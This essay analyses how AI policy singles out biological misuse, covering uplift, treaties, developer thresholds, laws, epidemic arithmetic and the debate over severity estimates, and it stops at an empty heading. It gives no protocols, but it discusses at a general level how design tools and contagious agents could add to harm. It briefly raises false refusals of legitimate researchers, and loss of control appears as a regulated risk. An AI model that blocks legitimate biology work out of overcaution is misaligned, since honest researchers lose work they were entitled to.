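# Why AI policy treats biological misuse differently from other severe risks

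## What biological misuse is and how AI policy sets it apart

In AI policy, biological misuse is the use of an AI system to help obtain, make or release a disease agent or toxin in order to cause harm. Most harmful requests to a chatbot fall under its developer's general rules of use. For biological weapons, developers also build dedicated filters and run tests before release, and in California and the European Union a law or an official code explicitly mentions the subject.

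In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the US Congress that AI could soon help unskilled people mount large-scale biological attacks. Senators of both parties were alarmed, according to OODA Loop's *Dozens of Top Scientists Sign Effort to Prevent A.I. Bioweapons* (2024). In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to stop people using AI to make biological weapons. They are rivals who have disagreed publicly about much else, and Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* treated their joint call as unusual.

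### The hazard and its neighbours

A biological weapon uses a virus, bacterium or fungus, or a toxin that a living thing produces, such as botulinum toxin or ricin. Nerve gases and other chemical weapons are made by chemical synthesis. The Greek news site enikos.gr gives this distinction in its account of a *New York Times* analysis from September 2026. Both the biological and chemical weapons treaties cover toxins.

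Misuse is intentional, unlike laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks. In a laboratory accident, a researcher with lawful aims accidentally lets an agent escape. In a natural outbreak, a disease passes to people from animals or the environment. Some events are hard to classify. The anthrax that killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 escaped by accident from a military plant that was making it for weapons, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat for years. The distinction still matters because different measures work on different sources. Vaccines and disease surveillance help whatever the origin of an outbreak, while a filter on a chatbot's answers helps only against misuse.

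Policy documents often fold biology into a wider category, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). Anthropic's statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025 listed CBRN beside cyberattacks and autonomy as risks that governments should help to measure. That same month, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology to announce the change, mentioned only chemical and biological weapons of the four CBRN weapon types. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but did not include chemical or nuclear weapons. A rule about CBRN gives biology the same standing as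 three other kinds of weapon, so it is weak evidence that its drafters thought biology special, much weaker than a rule about biology alone.

### Dual use

Biology is full of dual-use knowledge and tools, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists faster drug discovery, better mRNA design and personalised medicine as benefits of AI in biotechnology, but notes that the same tools can cut the expertise, time and cost of designing or making a biological weapon.

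A report that Anthropic published in September 2026 illustrates how hard it is to sort legitimate research from misuse. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* describes five cases over eight months in which the company cut off scientists who were using Claude for work on dangerous pathogens. One involved a grant application for research, planned at a military institute, that would make the chikungunya virus more infectious, and another concerned bird flu. In each case, Anthropic suspected that the users had links to a government or military in a country it does not serve, saw that they had hidden their identities and locations, or both. It closed the accounts even though it found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to do harm and allowed that the work might have been vaccine research.

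On a strict reading of the definition, nobody has shown that any of the five was biological misuse. They were suspicious uses of dual-use knowledge. Anthropic calls the difficulty "plausible deniability", meaning that a capable actor can present each request as ordinary science, and only the pattern gives cause for concern. Caution here leads to false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks legitimate requests from honest researchers.

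### Uplift, and two kinds of AI model

An AI system adds to the danger only to the extent that it helps someone do what they otherwise could not. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a task with AI than with the tools already available, usually the internet. Zhang and colleagues use the same baseline of "internet-only resources" in their February 2026 paper on novices and biology tasks, which Hindustan Times quotes. Measured this way, a chatbot that correctly recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the book.

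The uplift that would matter most is in tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In an analysis on enikos.gr, Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that a chatbot offers a malicious user much more than a search engine does, because the user can keep asking follow-up questions when something goes wrong. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, judges in the same piece that the net effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity risk is "relatively limited". These views are compatible, since Inglesby is describing how chatbots can help a malicious user and Endy is estimating how much they currently affect the overall risk.

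Both men are talking about general chat models, which learn mainly from text and so work mostly with what scientists have already written down. A biological design tool, by contrast, is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, that can propose sequences that do not exist in nature. The best-known recent example is Evo 2, from Stanford and the Arc Institute. Its makers used it to generate hundreds of thousands of candidate genomes for a family of viruses that infect only the bacterium *E. coli*, and 16 of these yielded working viruses. The makers had excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data.

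Safeguards for chat models transfer poorly to design tools, because the two pose different policy problems. A chat model might bring an unskilled person closer to a level of competence that others already have. A design tool is of little use to somebody who cannot work in a laboratory, but it might extend what a skilled person can make. Chat models also usually run on a company's servers, where the company can monitor their use, while a design tool can be small and academic, and its makers may simply publish it.

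### Who might do it

Discussions of the risk focus on four kinds of actor. A novice has little or no laboratory training. Amodei's most quoted fear is about novices. In a January 2026 essay, reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026), he imagines "a genius in everyone's pocket" that turns anybody into a virologist. A trained individual already has the skill and perhaps the access. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist, Bruce Ivins, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. An organised group has money and more people, but can still fail. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried biological agents in the early 1990s, failed, and killed people with nerve gas instead. A state has laboratories, salaried staff and secrecy laws.

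AI would help different actors in different ways. A novice lacks nearly everything, so in principle has the most to gain, but would also have the most work left after a chatbot had answered their questions. A state weapons programme needs little teaching and might want a design tool or a faster research assistant.

The public argument, as in Amodei's warning, is about novices, but the five cases in Anthropic's September report point to working scientists, some with suspected state ties. This difference may only reflect who gets noticed, since a company that looks for sophisticated concealment will find sophisticated users. Still, evidence about one kind of actor does not carry over to another, so readers should ask which kind any claim about "the bioweapons risk" concerns.

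### The law before AI

States had banned biological weapons long before AI became a concern. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods" in war. It still allowed states to develop and store such weapons, and many joined while reserving the right to use them in retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union later built very large stocks.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, went further. Its parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may hold a dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine but not to make a bomb. The treaty's central clause therefore accounts for dual use. This has kept the ban broad enough to cover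 technology that nobody foresaw in 1972, but it has also made breaches hard to prove.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. It has only a small support office and voluntary exchanges of information, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing inspectorate. States spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The danger of relying on trust was already clear by then, because the Soviet Union had joined the convention and secretly continued a large programme, including work on smallpox, while the United States destroyed its stocks and kept to defensive research.

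The treaties bind states, but the convention also obliges each party to outlaw the same conduct on its own territory, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to keep such weapons from private groups. Making a biological weapon with the help of AI is therefore already a serious crime in most of the world. The older law doesn't provide a way to detect an attempt in time, and most AI measures try to provide one.

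### The forms that special treatment takes

Much of AI policy on biological misuse consists of rules that developers have written for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both set capability thresholds for biology, which are levels of model ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Developers also block a narrow class of answers, mostly with classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' questions and the main model's replies. Public bodies have included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks in general AI rules, such as California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Some government measures apply to biological models or to companies that make DNA to order, rather than to chatbots.

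| Form | Dated example | What it singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | A "High" level for models that give novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat |
| Blocked answers | Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, May 2025 | Help with CBRN weapons, with biology the main concern |
| Law that names CBRN | California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, as one route to "catastrophic risk" |
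| Code that names CBRN | EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN, as one of four risks that signatories must always assess |
| Rule for biological models | US Executive Order 14110, October 2023; revoked January 2025 | A duty to report above 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, against 10²⁶ for others |
| Rule for DNA orders | US AI Action Plan, July 2025 (a recommendation) | Screening of orders and customers by suppliers to federally funded research |

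ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3, a tier in Anthropic's policy. Its threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a CBRN weapon. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model met this threshold, though it had not established that it did. By January 2026, the document that guides Claude's training also included a list of "hard constraints", which are things the model should never do, whatever a user instructs. The list includes helping with any of the four types of CBRN weapon.

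The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks only the biological and chemical parts of CBRN, which it groups together, and moves nuclear and radiological risk to a list of subjects for further research.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code has a separate rule for biology. SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The ways a model could contribute include helping with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a serious cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and escaping its developer's control. The EU code, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists CBRN alongside loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

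The executive order set a separate reporting threshold for models of biological sequences. It counted the arithmetic operations used in training, as a rough proxy for capability, and required developers above the threshold to tell the government about their models and safety tests. Models of biological sequences are far smaller than chat models, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed them all. The drafters therefore set the biological threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The reporting requirement lasted fifteen months and did not prohibit any models.

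Rules on DNA orders reflect a different view of where to intervene. In synthesis screening, sellers of made-to-order DNA check what a customer wants and who the customer is. In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins signed an agreement that favoured controls on DNA-making equipment and none on AI models. David Baker of the University of Washington, who helped organise it, said in remarks relayed by OODA Loop that a design must leave the computer and become physical DNA before it can do anything, "and that is the appropriate place to regulate." Amodei (2026) instead emphasises the developer's role in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its makers install and how they test them. Baker's fellow signatories had an interest in keeping their own tools unregulated, but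 his point still holds, at least for design tools. However, the effectiveness of screening depends on its coverage, and the Belfer Center notes that American screening rules do not bind the whole private market.

### Developments since 2025

The reporting threshold ended with the change of government in Washington, but federal interest in biology continued. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opposes most AI regulation but includes a section on biosecurity. It recommends requiring all institutions that receive federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and enforcing this rather than relying on voluntary promises. It also recommends that suppliers share data on suspicious customers and that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Congress has been slower to act. In June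 2026 the heads of the main AI companies signed an open letter urging mandatory screening and record-keeping for synthetic DNA, but Hindustan Times reported that autumn that no such law had passed.

In October 2026 Britain put money into defence by announcing an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit body with £100 million of public funding. The lab will initially work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, according to a government text carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Another £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures brings the wider initiative to £165 million, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged up to £200 million more, nearly all of it as credit for using their own models. They will also give the lab trusted access,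 meaning access to capabilities that a developer withholds from the public but opens to vetted users. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that details of the lab's remit had yet to appear. As described, the lab is the easiest of these measures to justify, because it restricts nobody and would help against natural epidemics even if AI never helped an attacker.

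The most ambitious proposal came a month earlier. On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing the advance of AI capabilities. According to enikos.gr, its proposed measures included a ban on using AI to produce biological weapons and a ban on companies letting their customers do so. Amodei took the idea to the UN Security Council on 23 September. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he offered it as a starting point, and *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the reasoning, which was to begin with narrow agreements that all countries can support. The United States said at the same meeting that it opposed a global regulatory body, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

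Such a ban would add very little to states' legal obligations, because the 1972 convention already forbids them to develop biological weapons by any means, including with AI. The duty on companies would be new, since no treaty now obliges an AI developer to stop its customers from developing these weapons. Enforcement is the harder part. Amodei paired the ban with a proposal for systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify what others are doing. Without something of that kind, an AI ban would repeat the convention's chief weakness, its lack of verification. The ban is appealing as diplomacy because no government will defend the opposite position, but that is also a reason to expect that governments would sign it readily, whether or not they intended to comply.

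### What the evidence has to settle

Policymakers and companies treat biology differently from other risks. It has its own thresholds and filters, and for a time an American executive order set a separate figure for it. Whether they should treat it differently depends on how biological misuse compares with other harms a capable AI system might help someone cause, and there are three possible answers.

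Biological misuse may differ from other severe risks in kind, only in degree, or not in any way that matters. It would differ in kind if some feature of biological attack were absent from other hazards or defeated the usual remedies, and separate rules would then make sense even if attacks were very unlikely. That feature might be an agent's ability to multiply and spread by itself after release, though it would need careful stating because a computer worm also copies itself. If biological misuse differs only in degree, with worse outcomes or weaker defences than cyberattack or chemical weapons, it belongs under the same rules with stricter settings, which should change with the evidence. If it does not differ in any way that matters, its prominence would come from history, from dread, or from the fact that everyone is willing to condemn it.

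Whether biological misuse differs enough from other severe risks to justify special treatment may depend on the measure. The difference might justify DNA screening, which places little burden on most customers, but not blocking a class of questions that working biologists ask every day.

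## How severe a biological attack could be

Amodei's January 2026 essay, the one that imagines a genius in everyone's pocket, also warns that malicious people may gain "an easy way to kill millions of people", in a passage that Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes. Very few weapons that a small group could hold would kill so many. A disease might, because the people who catch it do most of the spreading. The argument behind the fear runs like this:

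1. Some disease agents pass from person to person.
2. With such an agent, the amount that an attacker releases does not limit the number of people who die.
3. Natural pandemics, which began with a handful of infections, have killed tens of millions.
4. So a single attack could kill on a scale that few other weapons reach.

The claims about disease are well supported, but only for some agents. The conclusion adds the claim that an attacker could deliberately cause what has so far happened naturally, and most of the serious disagreement is about that claim.

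### How an outbreak grows

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. Suppose R is 2 and nobody is immune. One case infects two people, those two infect four, and the nth generation contains 2ⁿ new cases. The twentieth generation has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, new cases, and the total by then is about twice that. If a generation takes five days, the outbreak reaches this size in a little over three months.

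If R is 0.9, the chain ends after an average of 10 cases in total. The expected number of cases is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9).

The size of the release strongly affects the total number of infections when R is below 1, but barely affects it when R is above 1. At R = 0.9, starting with a thousand infected people instead of one raises the expected total from 10 to 10,000, so an attacker who wants a thousand times the harm must infect a thousand times as many people directly. At R = 2, the larger start puts the epidemic only about ten generations ahead, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. It reaches any given size some fifty days sooner, but its final size barely changes. In the simplest textbook model, where people mix at random and never change their behaviour, a disease with an R of 2 eventually infects about 80% of a large population, whether the outbreak takes off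 from one case or from a thousand.

In a real outbreak, R, the average number of people each case infects, falls as people become immune, stay at home or get vaccinated. Even with an R of 2, about one in five chains of infection that begin with a single case die out by chance, and more do so if a few people cause most of the infections. R also doesn't measure how deadly a disease is. A million cases would cause a thousand deaths if the disease kills one patient in a thousand, and a hundred thousand if it kills one in ten.

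The arithmetic also limits the argument to agents that spread from person to person. Ricin and botulinum toxin poison only the people who receive a dose, and anthrax, though an infection, almost never passes between people. An attacker using agents like these has to make and deliver enough for every victim, as with a chemical weapon. A large release in a crowded city might still kill a great many people, but the death toll of a pandemic doesn't justify a rule about ricin. Most of the policies in the previous section put toxins and contagious viruses under one heading.

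### What epidemics and attackers have killed

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) gives a range of 17 to 100 million deaths for the influenza pandemic of 1918–20. The figures come from popular lists and encyclopedias, and the wide range reflects how poorly much of the world kept records. For COVID-19, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a figure of more than 25 million deaths in *The Precipice Revisited*. That figure must include deaths not officially attributed to the virus, since governments have reported only about seven million.

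The death tolls of past attacks are far smaller than these numbers. According to Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, are the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. Her other cases, including a salmonella poisoning meant to swing a local election and two attempts to mail ricin, killed nobody.

Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example in this debate. The sect had money and several thousand members, some with advanced training in chemistry and biology, yet it failed to make a weapon out of anthrax. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people and severely injured 50 others by Transformer's count, and Ord puts the toll of all its attacks with sarin and VX, another nerve agent, at 22 dead and thousands injured. The subway attack was clumsy, and Transformer estimates that a competent one could have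 killed hundreds, perhaps thousands. Even that toll would have been far below that of a pandemic.

| Event | Spreads from victim to victim? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 14th century | Yes, often by way of fleas | 75–200 million (Cirillo and Taleb) |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | Yes | 17–100 million (Cirillo and Taleb) |
| COVID-19 | Yes | More than 25 million (Ord) |
| Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax programme | No | None known |
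| Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack, 1995 | No | 14 (Transformer) |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | No | 5 (Transformer) |

Even the lowest estimate for 1918 is more than three million times the toll of the anthrax letters. But the comparison is lopsided because none of the attacks in the table used a contagious disease. The few known attempts to spread one come from war. In 1763 a British commander in North America, Jeffery Amherst, plotted to give smallpox to Native Americans. About a hundred died in the Ohio Country that year, and Transformer notes that nobody can tell how many of those deaths his plan caused and how many came from outbreaks already under way. The Japanese army caused outbreaks of plague in China during the Second World War, and historians still dispute how many people they killed. These cases show that deliberate spread is possible, though none of them became a pandemic.

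### Heavy-tailed risk

Epidemics vary so much in size that the usual statistics describe them poorly. A risk is heavy-tailed when a few rare, very large events account for most of the expected harm. Human height, by contrast, is not heavy-tailed, and the tallest of a thousand adults barely affects their average height.

Cirillo and Taleb collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people and the mean was 4.9 million, about 64 times as many. The Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza account for nearly three quarters of all the deaths. Without the Black Death alone, the mean would drop to about 3 million. Spread evenly over some 2,450 years, the deaths come to around 143,000 a year, but most years had far fewer deaths from these epidemics and a few had millions. Preparations sized for 143,000 deaths a year would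 have been excessive in nearly every year and far too small in the worst ones.

Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that the growth rates of epidemics vary only modestly while their tolls vary enormously. This happens because growth compounds. If each case infects an average of 1.8 people (an R of 1.8), one case leads to about 127,000 new cases in the twentieth generation. With an R of 2.2, which is about a fifth higher, it leads to about 7 million, or 55 times as many.

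Suppose an epidemic's toll after time t is X = e^(rt), where r is the growth rate, and that higher growth rates are exponentially rarer, with the chance of a rate above s equal to e^(−λs). The toll exceeds x only when r exceeds (ln x)/t, which has probability x^(−λ/t). This is a power law, the standard example of a heavy tail. Its exponent λ/t shrinks as t grows, so the tail gets heavier the longer an epidemic runs before something stops it.

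Cirillo and Taleb claim that the death tolls of the largest epidemics follow a power law, with the chance of a toll above x falling roughly as x^(−0.6). Epidemics that pass ten times a given toll would then be only about four times as rare as those that pass the toll itself. A power law with an exponent below 1 has no finite mean, so the average of the data never settles, because new records keep pulling it up. The true mean must be finite, since no disease can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore cap the toll at the world's population, which gives a corrected average of 7 million deaths per epidemic. The tail of the distribution stayed about as heavy when they tested whether bad historical records had produced the result, by changing every toll at random by up to 20% in ten thousand runs and dropping between one and seven epidemics in another ten thousand.

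Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputes the claim that the mean is infinite. He fitted the same 72 death tolls with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve and the mean is finite. The distribution fit well, and artificial data drawn from it showed the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had read as signs of an infinite mean. A power law did about as well only for the 21 deadliest epidemics, those above roughly 350,000 deaths. The original estimate is also compatible with a finite mean, since it lies little more than one standard error from the point at which the mean becomes finite.

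Corral seems to be right that 72 data points cannot settle the matter, but the distribution he proposes instead is also heavy-tailed. The parameters he reports imply a median of about 73,000 deaths and a mean of about 25 million, which is hundreds of times larger. That mean is also five times the average for the 72 actual epidemics, because a sample that small will usually miss the largest events his curve allows.

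Cirillo and Taleb argue against comparing deaths from contagious disease with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, because only the disease deaths could multiply a thousandfold from one year to the next. They want governments to plan for the worst pandemic that might occur, as the Dutch plan their sea defences for the highest water they might face rather than the average tide. Five deaths from bioterrorism since the 1980s are therefore poor evidence that the danger is small.

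Both analyses, however, describe only how severe epidemics became once they had killed more than 1,000 people. Neither estimates the probability that someone will start one, and without that probability a heavy tail could justify almost any spending.

### Ord's estimate and Thorstad's objections

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, compared with 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. He defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation.

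An existential catastrophe is a far higher bar than "catastrophe" in ordinary policy language. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), an academic review, reports that researchers have proposed thresholds for a global catastrophe of 10 million deaths and of 10% of the world's population. COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza passed the lower threshold but came nowhere near the higher one. The Black Death easily passed the higher one, and humanity still recovered. Ord writes that COVID-19 was not an existential risk. He also warns, as quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, that readers should not take his numbers as objective or precise, only as showing the right order of magnitude.

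The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Ord has not justified even the order of magnitude of his 1 in 30 estimate. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) goes through the relevant chapter of Ord's book and asks whether each passage supports that figure.

Thorstad begins with natural disease, where Ord's own evidence is mostly reassuring. Plagues that killed a quarter to a half of the people in a region did not permanently destroy civilisation there. The fossil record suggests that disease rarely drives mammal species extinct, and Thorstad knows of only one confirmed case, a rat on Christmas Island. For Ord, the remaining risk is that civilisation collapses permanently, but Thorstad thinks Ord gives no argument that this has a probability anywhere near 1 in 10,000. Probabilities can be much smaller than that, and Thorstad doubts that anybody thinks 10,000 repeats of COVID-19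 would include one existential catastrophe.

Ord describes experiments that made bird flu transmissible between mammals, and a long list of pathogen escapes from secure laboratories. Thorstad accepts these facts but argues that they show an accident could cause a pandemic like that of 1918, not an existential catastrophe. In 2014 the US government commissioned a report on such research. The report runs to about a thousand pages and never mentions existential risk, and the largest death toll it models is 80 million.

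Ord also points to state weapons, describing a Soviet programme with 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories and a stockpile that reportedly included over 20 tons each of smallpox and plague. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how little the programme achieved. He quotes a weapons expert who concluded that in twenty years the Soviets never developed a biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of even one battle. Ord also suggests that states might build a civilisation-ending pathogen as a deterrent. Thorstad replies that states already have nuclear weapons, which they can aim at specific targets.

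Ord's remaining argument is that as biotechnology gets cheaper and easier to use, more people gain access to it, which raises the chance that one of them wants to cause a global disaster. He gives the sect Aum Shinrikyo as an example of such people. Thorstad denies that the sect wanted to destroy humanity, and says that even if it did, Ord would still need to show that the technology will soon let such a group succeed. He cites a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect that a real attack would most likely involve a poor strain and crude delivery, and cause far fewer casualties than in the usual scenarios. He adds that even the published power-law estimate most favourable to Ord is orders of magnitude lower than 1 in 30.

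In the comments on *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Steven Byrnes objected to the thought experiment about COVID-19, a disease that kills far fewer than 5% of those it infects. He thought the experiment should instead consider 10,000 different natural pandemics and ask how many would kill more than half the people they infected. He also thought Thorstad's evidence came from the wrong period. Ord's estimate runs to about the end of the century, and the abilities of Soviet laboratories in 1985 or amateur biologists in 2023 are weak evidence of what people will be able to do in 2085. Vasco Grilo answered that defences will improve too, so the net effect is not obvious, and that Ord had still not supplied the missing argument.

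Other commenters disputed Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's figure. One found that the evidence for it consisted of two papers with seven authors in total and a panel of four experts. Another pointed to a large forecasting tournament on existential risks. Thorstad had reported that the tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, cut their median estimate of the risk from engineered pathogens from 0.1% to 0.01%, but not that the specialists raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%. The specialists' estimate is still lower than Ord's 3.3%, but it is strange to call that deep scepticism. However, about 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended a meetup of effective altruists, the movement to which Ord belongs, so they may not represent the field.

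Peeter Laas, a geneticist who spent 13 years on a European government's biosafety advisory board, sided with Thorstad. He argued that the Soviet Union kept tons of anthrax and smallpox because without a large delivery system, an attack would never be more than a regional incident. Jeff Kaufman replied that this overlooks contagion, since a small start can be enough to infect much of the world. By the arithmetic above, Laas is right about anthrax but probably wrong about smallpox, because a smallpox outbreak can grow from a small amount, even if an army may want tons of it to infect many places at once.

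Thorstad wins the argument about support, I would say, if the question is whether Ord derives 1 in 30 from anything.

Ord lists reasons for concern and then states a number without showing how he got from one to the other. But Thorstad has not shown that the true figure is low, and his appeal to expert opinion is weaker than he suggests. The long survival of mammals puts an upper limit on the risk from natural disease. There is no comparable record for engineered disease, so the two disagree largely about who bears the burden of proof.

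The severity argument holds without Ord's number. The government report that Thorstad cites against him models up to 80 million deaths, more than most estimates for the 1918 flu pandemic, and an attack that killed a fraction of that number would be by far the deadliest terrorist attack in history. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes such as pandemics, without relying on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

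If an attack that kills 20 million people had, hypothetically, a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected toll would be 20,000 deaths a year. For an attack of that size, the expected toll depends entirely on the probability, which people can at least be asked to estimate in a form that bears on policy. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. That threshold is tens of thousands of times lower than extinction but still far above the death toll of any terrorist attack so far.

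### What today's design tools could do

A committee of the US National Academies, private bodies that advise the government on science, examined how much harm AI design tools might make possible. The US Department of Defense sponsored its report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025). The committee considered three kinds of misuse and reached a different conclusion about each.

The committee found that existing tools could already design toxins, but that the resulting threat would probably stay at "the local level" and not grow into an epidemic. To help make an existing pathogen more harmful, the tools could model a few specific features linked to virulence, but they lacked the data to model the many interacting causes of disease. No tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. It thought that this ability, if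 tools ever gained it, would add more to the risk of a pandemic than the other two. In every case, someone would still have to physically make the agent, and the committee judged that AI did not necessarily make that easier.

According to these findings, AI tools were most capable with agents that do not spread from person to person and least capable with those that do. The tools of early 2025 alone would therefore have given policymakers little reason to focus on pandemic risk.

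These findings could become outdated, however. The committee advised the government to reassess the danger if a model appeared that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. The work with Evo 2 described earlier is a step in that direction, though it produced only viruses that infect bacteria, from a well-understood family. The committee also assessed design tools rather than chatbots, so its findings don't cover how much harm someone could do with a chatbot's help and an existing contagious agent. The argument that an attack could be severe does not depend on a new agent.

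### From natural pandemics to attacks

A natural pandemic can kill tens of millions of people. There are reasons to doubt that a biological attack could kill as many, and they are separate from the question of whether an attack could cause extinction.

Estimating the likely toll of a biological attack from famous pandemics such as 1918 would give too high a figure, because those pandemics are the rare cases in which a natural virus spread widely. Cirillo and Taleb left out every outbreak with fewer than 1,000 deaths, including MERS, a coronavirus that had killed 858 people by 2020. SARS, a related virus, killed a similar number. Far more often, an animal virus infects one person or a family and goes no further, and nobody records it. Nature has had an enormous number of these chances to produce a pandemic, while an attacker would get one or a few and would have to use whatever agent they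 could obtain.

Unlike nature, an attacker could choose an agent because it is deadly. Natural selection favours viruses that spread, whether or not they kill, and it works in small steps. Transformer notes that engineers can make several changes at once. The article also reports that experts doubt whether even the best virologists could now build a pathogen that is lethal, highly contagious and able to spread unnoticed. The worst scenarios therefore depend on a skill that probably nobody has yet, but an attack with a known contagious agent would not require it.

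Biosecurity practitioners with decades of laboratory experience raised a different objection in interviews with Olvera. They argued that for nearly any real purpose, a contagious virus is a worse weapon than a bomb or a gun. Its user can't time it or aim it, and can't protect their own side without a vaccination programme that would reveal the plan.

The difficulty of controlling a biological weapon convincingly explains why attacks are rare, but it does not make a successful one less severe. The same lack of control that deters a general or a guerrilla leader allows the toll to grow. It also means that those who would still choose such a weapon are disproportionately people who do not care whom they kill.

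Past attacks are weak evidence of how likely a biological attack is to cause a pandemic. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Suppose there were 24 and none caused a pandemic. If each attack had a 1 in 50 chance of causing one, there would still be about a 62% chance that none did. By the usual 95% standard, 24 attacks without a pandemic rule out only a chance per attack above roughly 1 in 8. The best-known attacks also used agents that do not spread readily between people, so there is even less evidence about agents that do.

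COVID-19 may be relevant evidence. Ord writes that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. If it did, a single accidental release has already killed more people than any weapon in history. If it did not, there is no modern example of a human release on that scale. Even if the virus did escape, an attacker would still need to obtain an agent that spreads as well, and very few of the agents that people have tried to use as weapons come close.

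## Why a biological release is hard to stop or undo

The toll of a contagious agent depends partly on how soon people can stop it, and much of the case for treating biology separately rests on the belief that they would be too late. Policy documents often express this by calling the harm irreversible, and OpenAI makes "irremediable" harm part of its test for which risks to track. A harm or decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or only at prohibitive cost. For a biological release, the word runs together four claims:

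- Nobody can bring back the people who die.
- Nobody can recall an agent that is already spreading.
- Nobody can quickly remove the weakness that lets it spread, which is usually that people have no immunity to it.
- Nobody can withdraw published knowledge, or the published weights of an AI model. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.)

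The claim about deaths is true of every fatal hazard, including car crashes, so it cannot justify separate rules for biology. The other claims are more accurate in some cases than in others.

### What people have managed to undo

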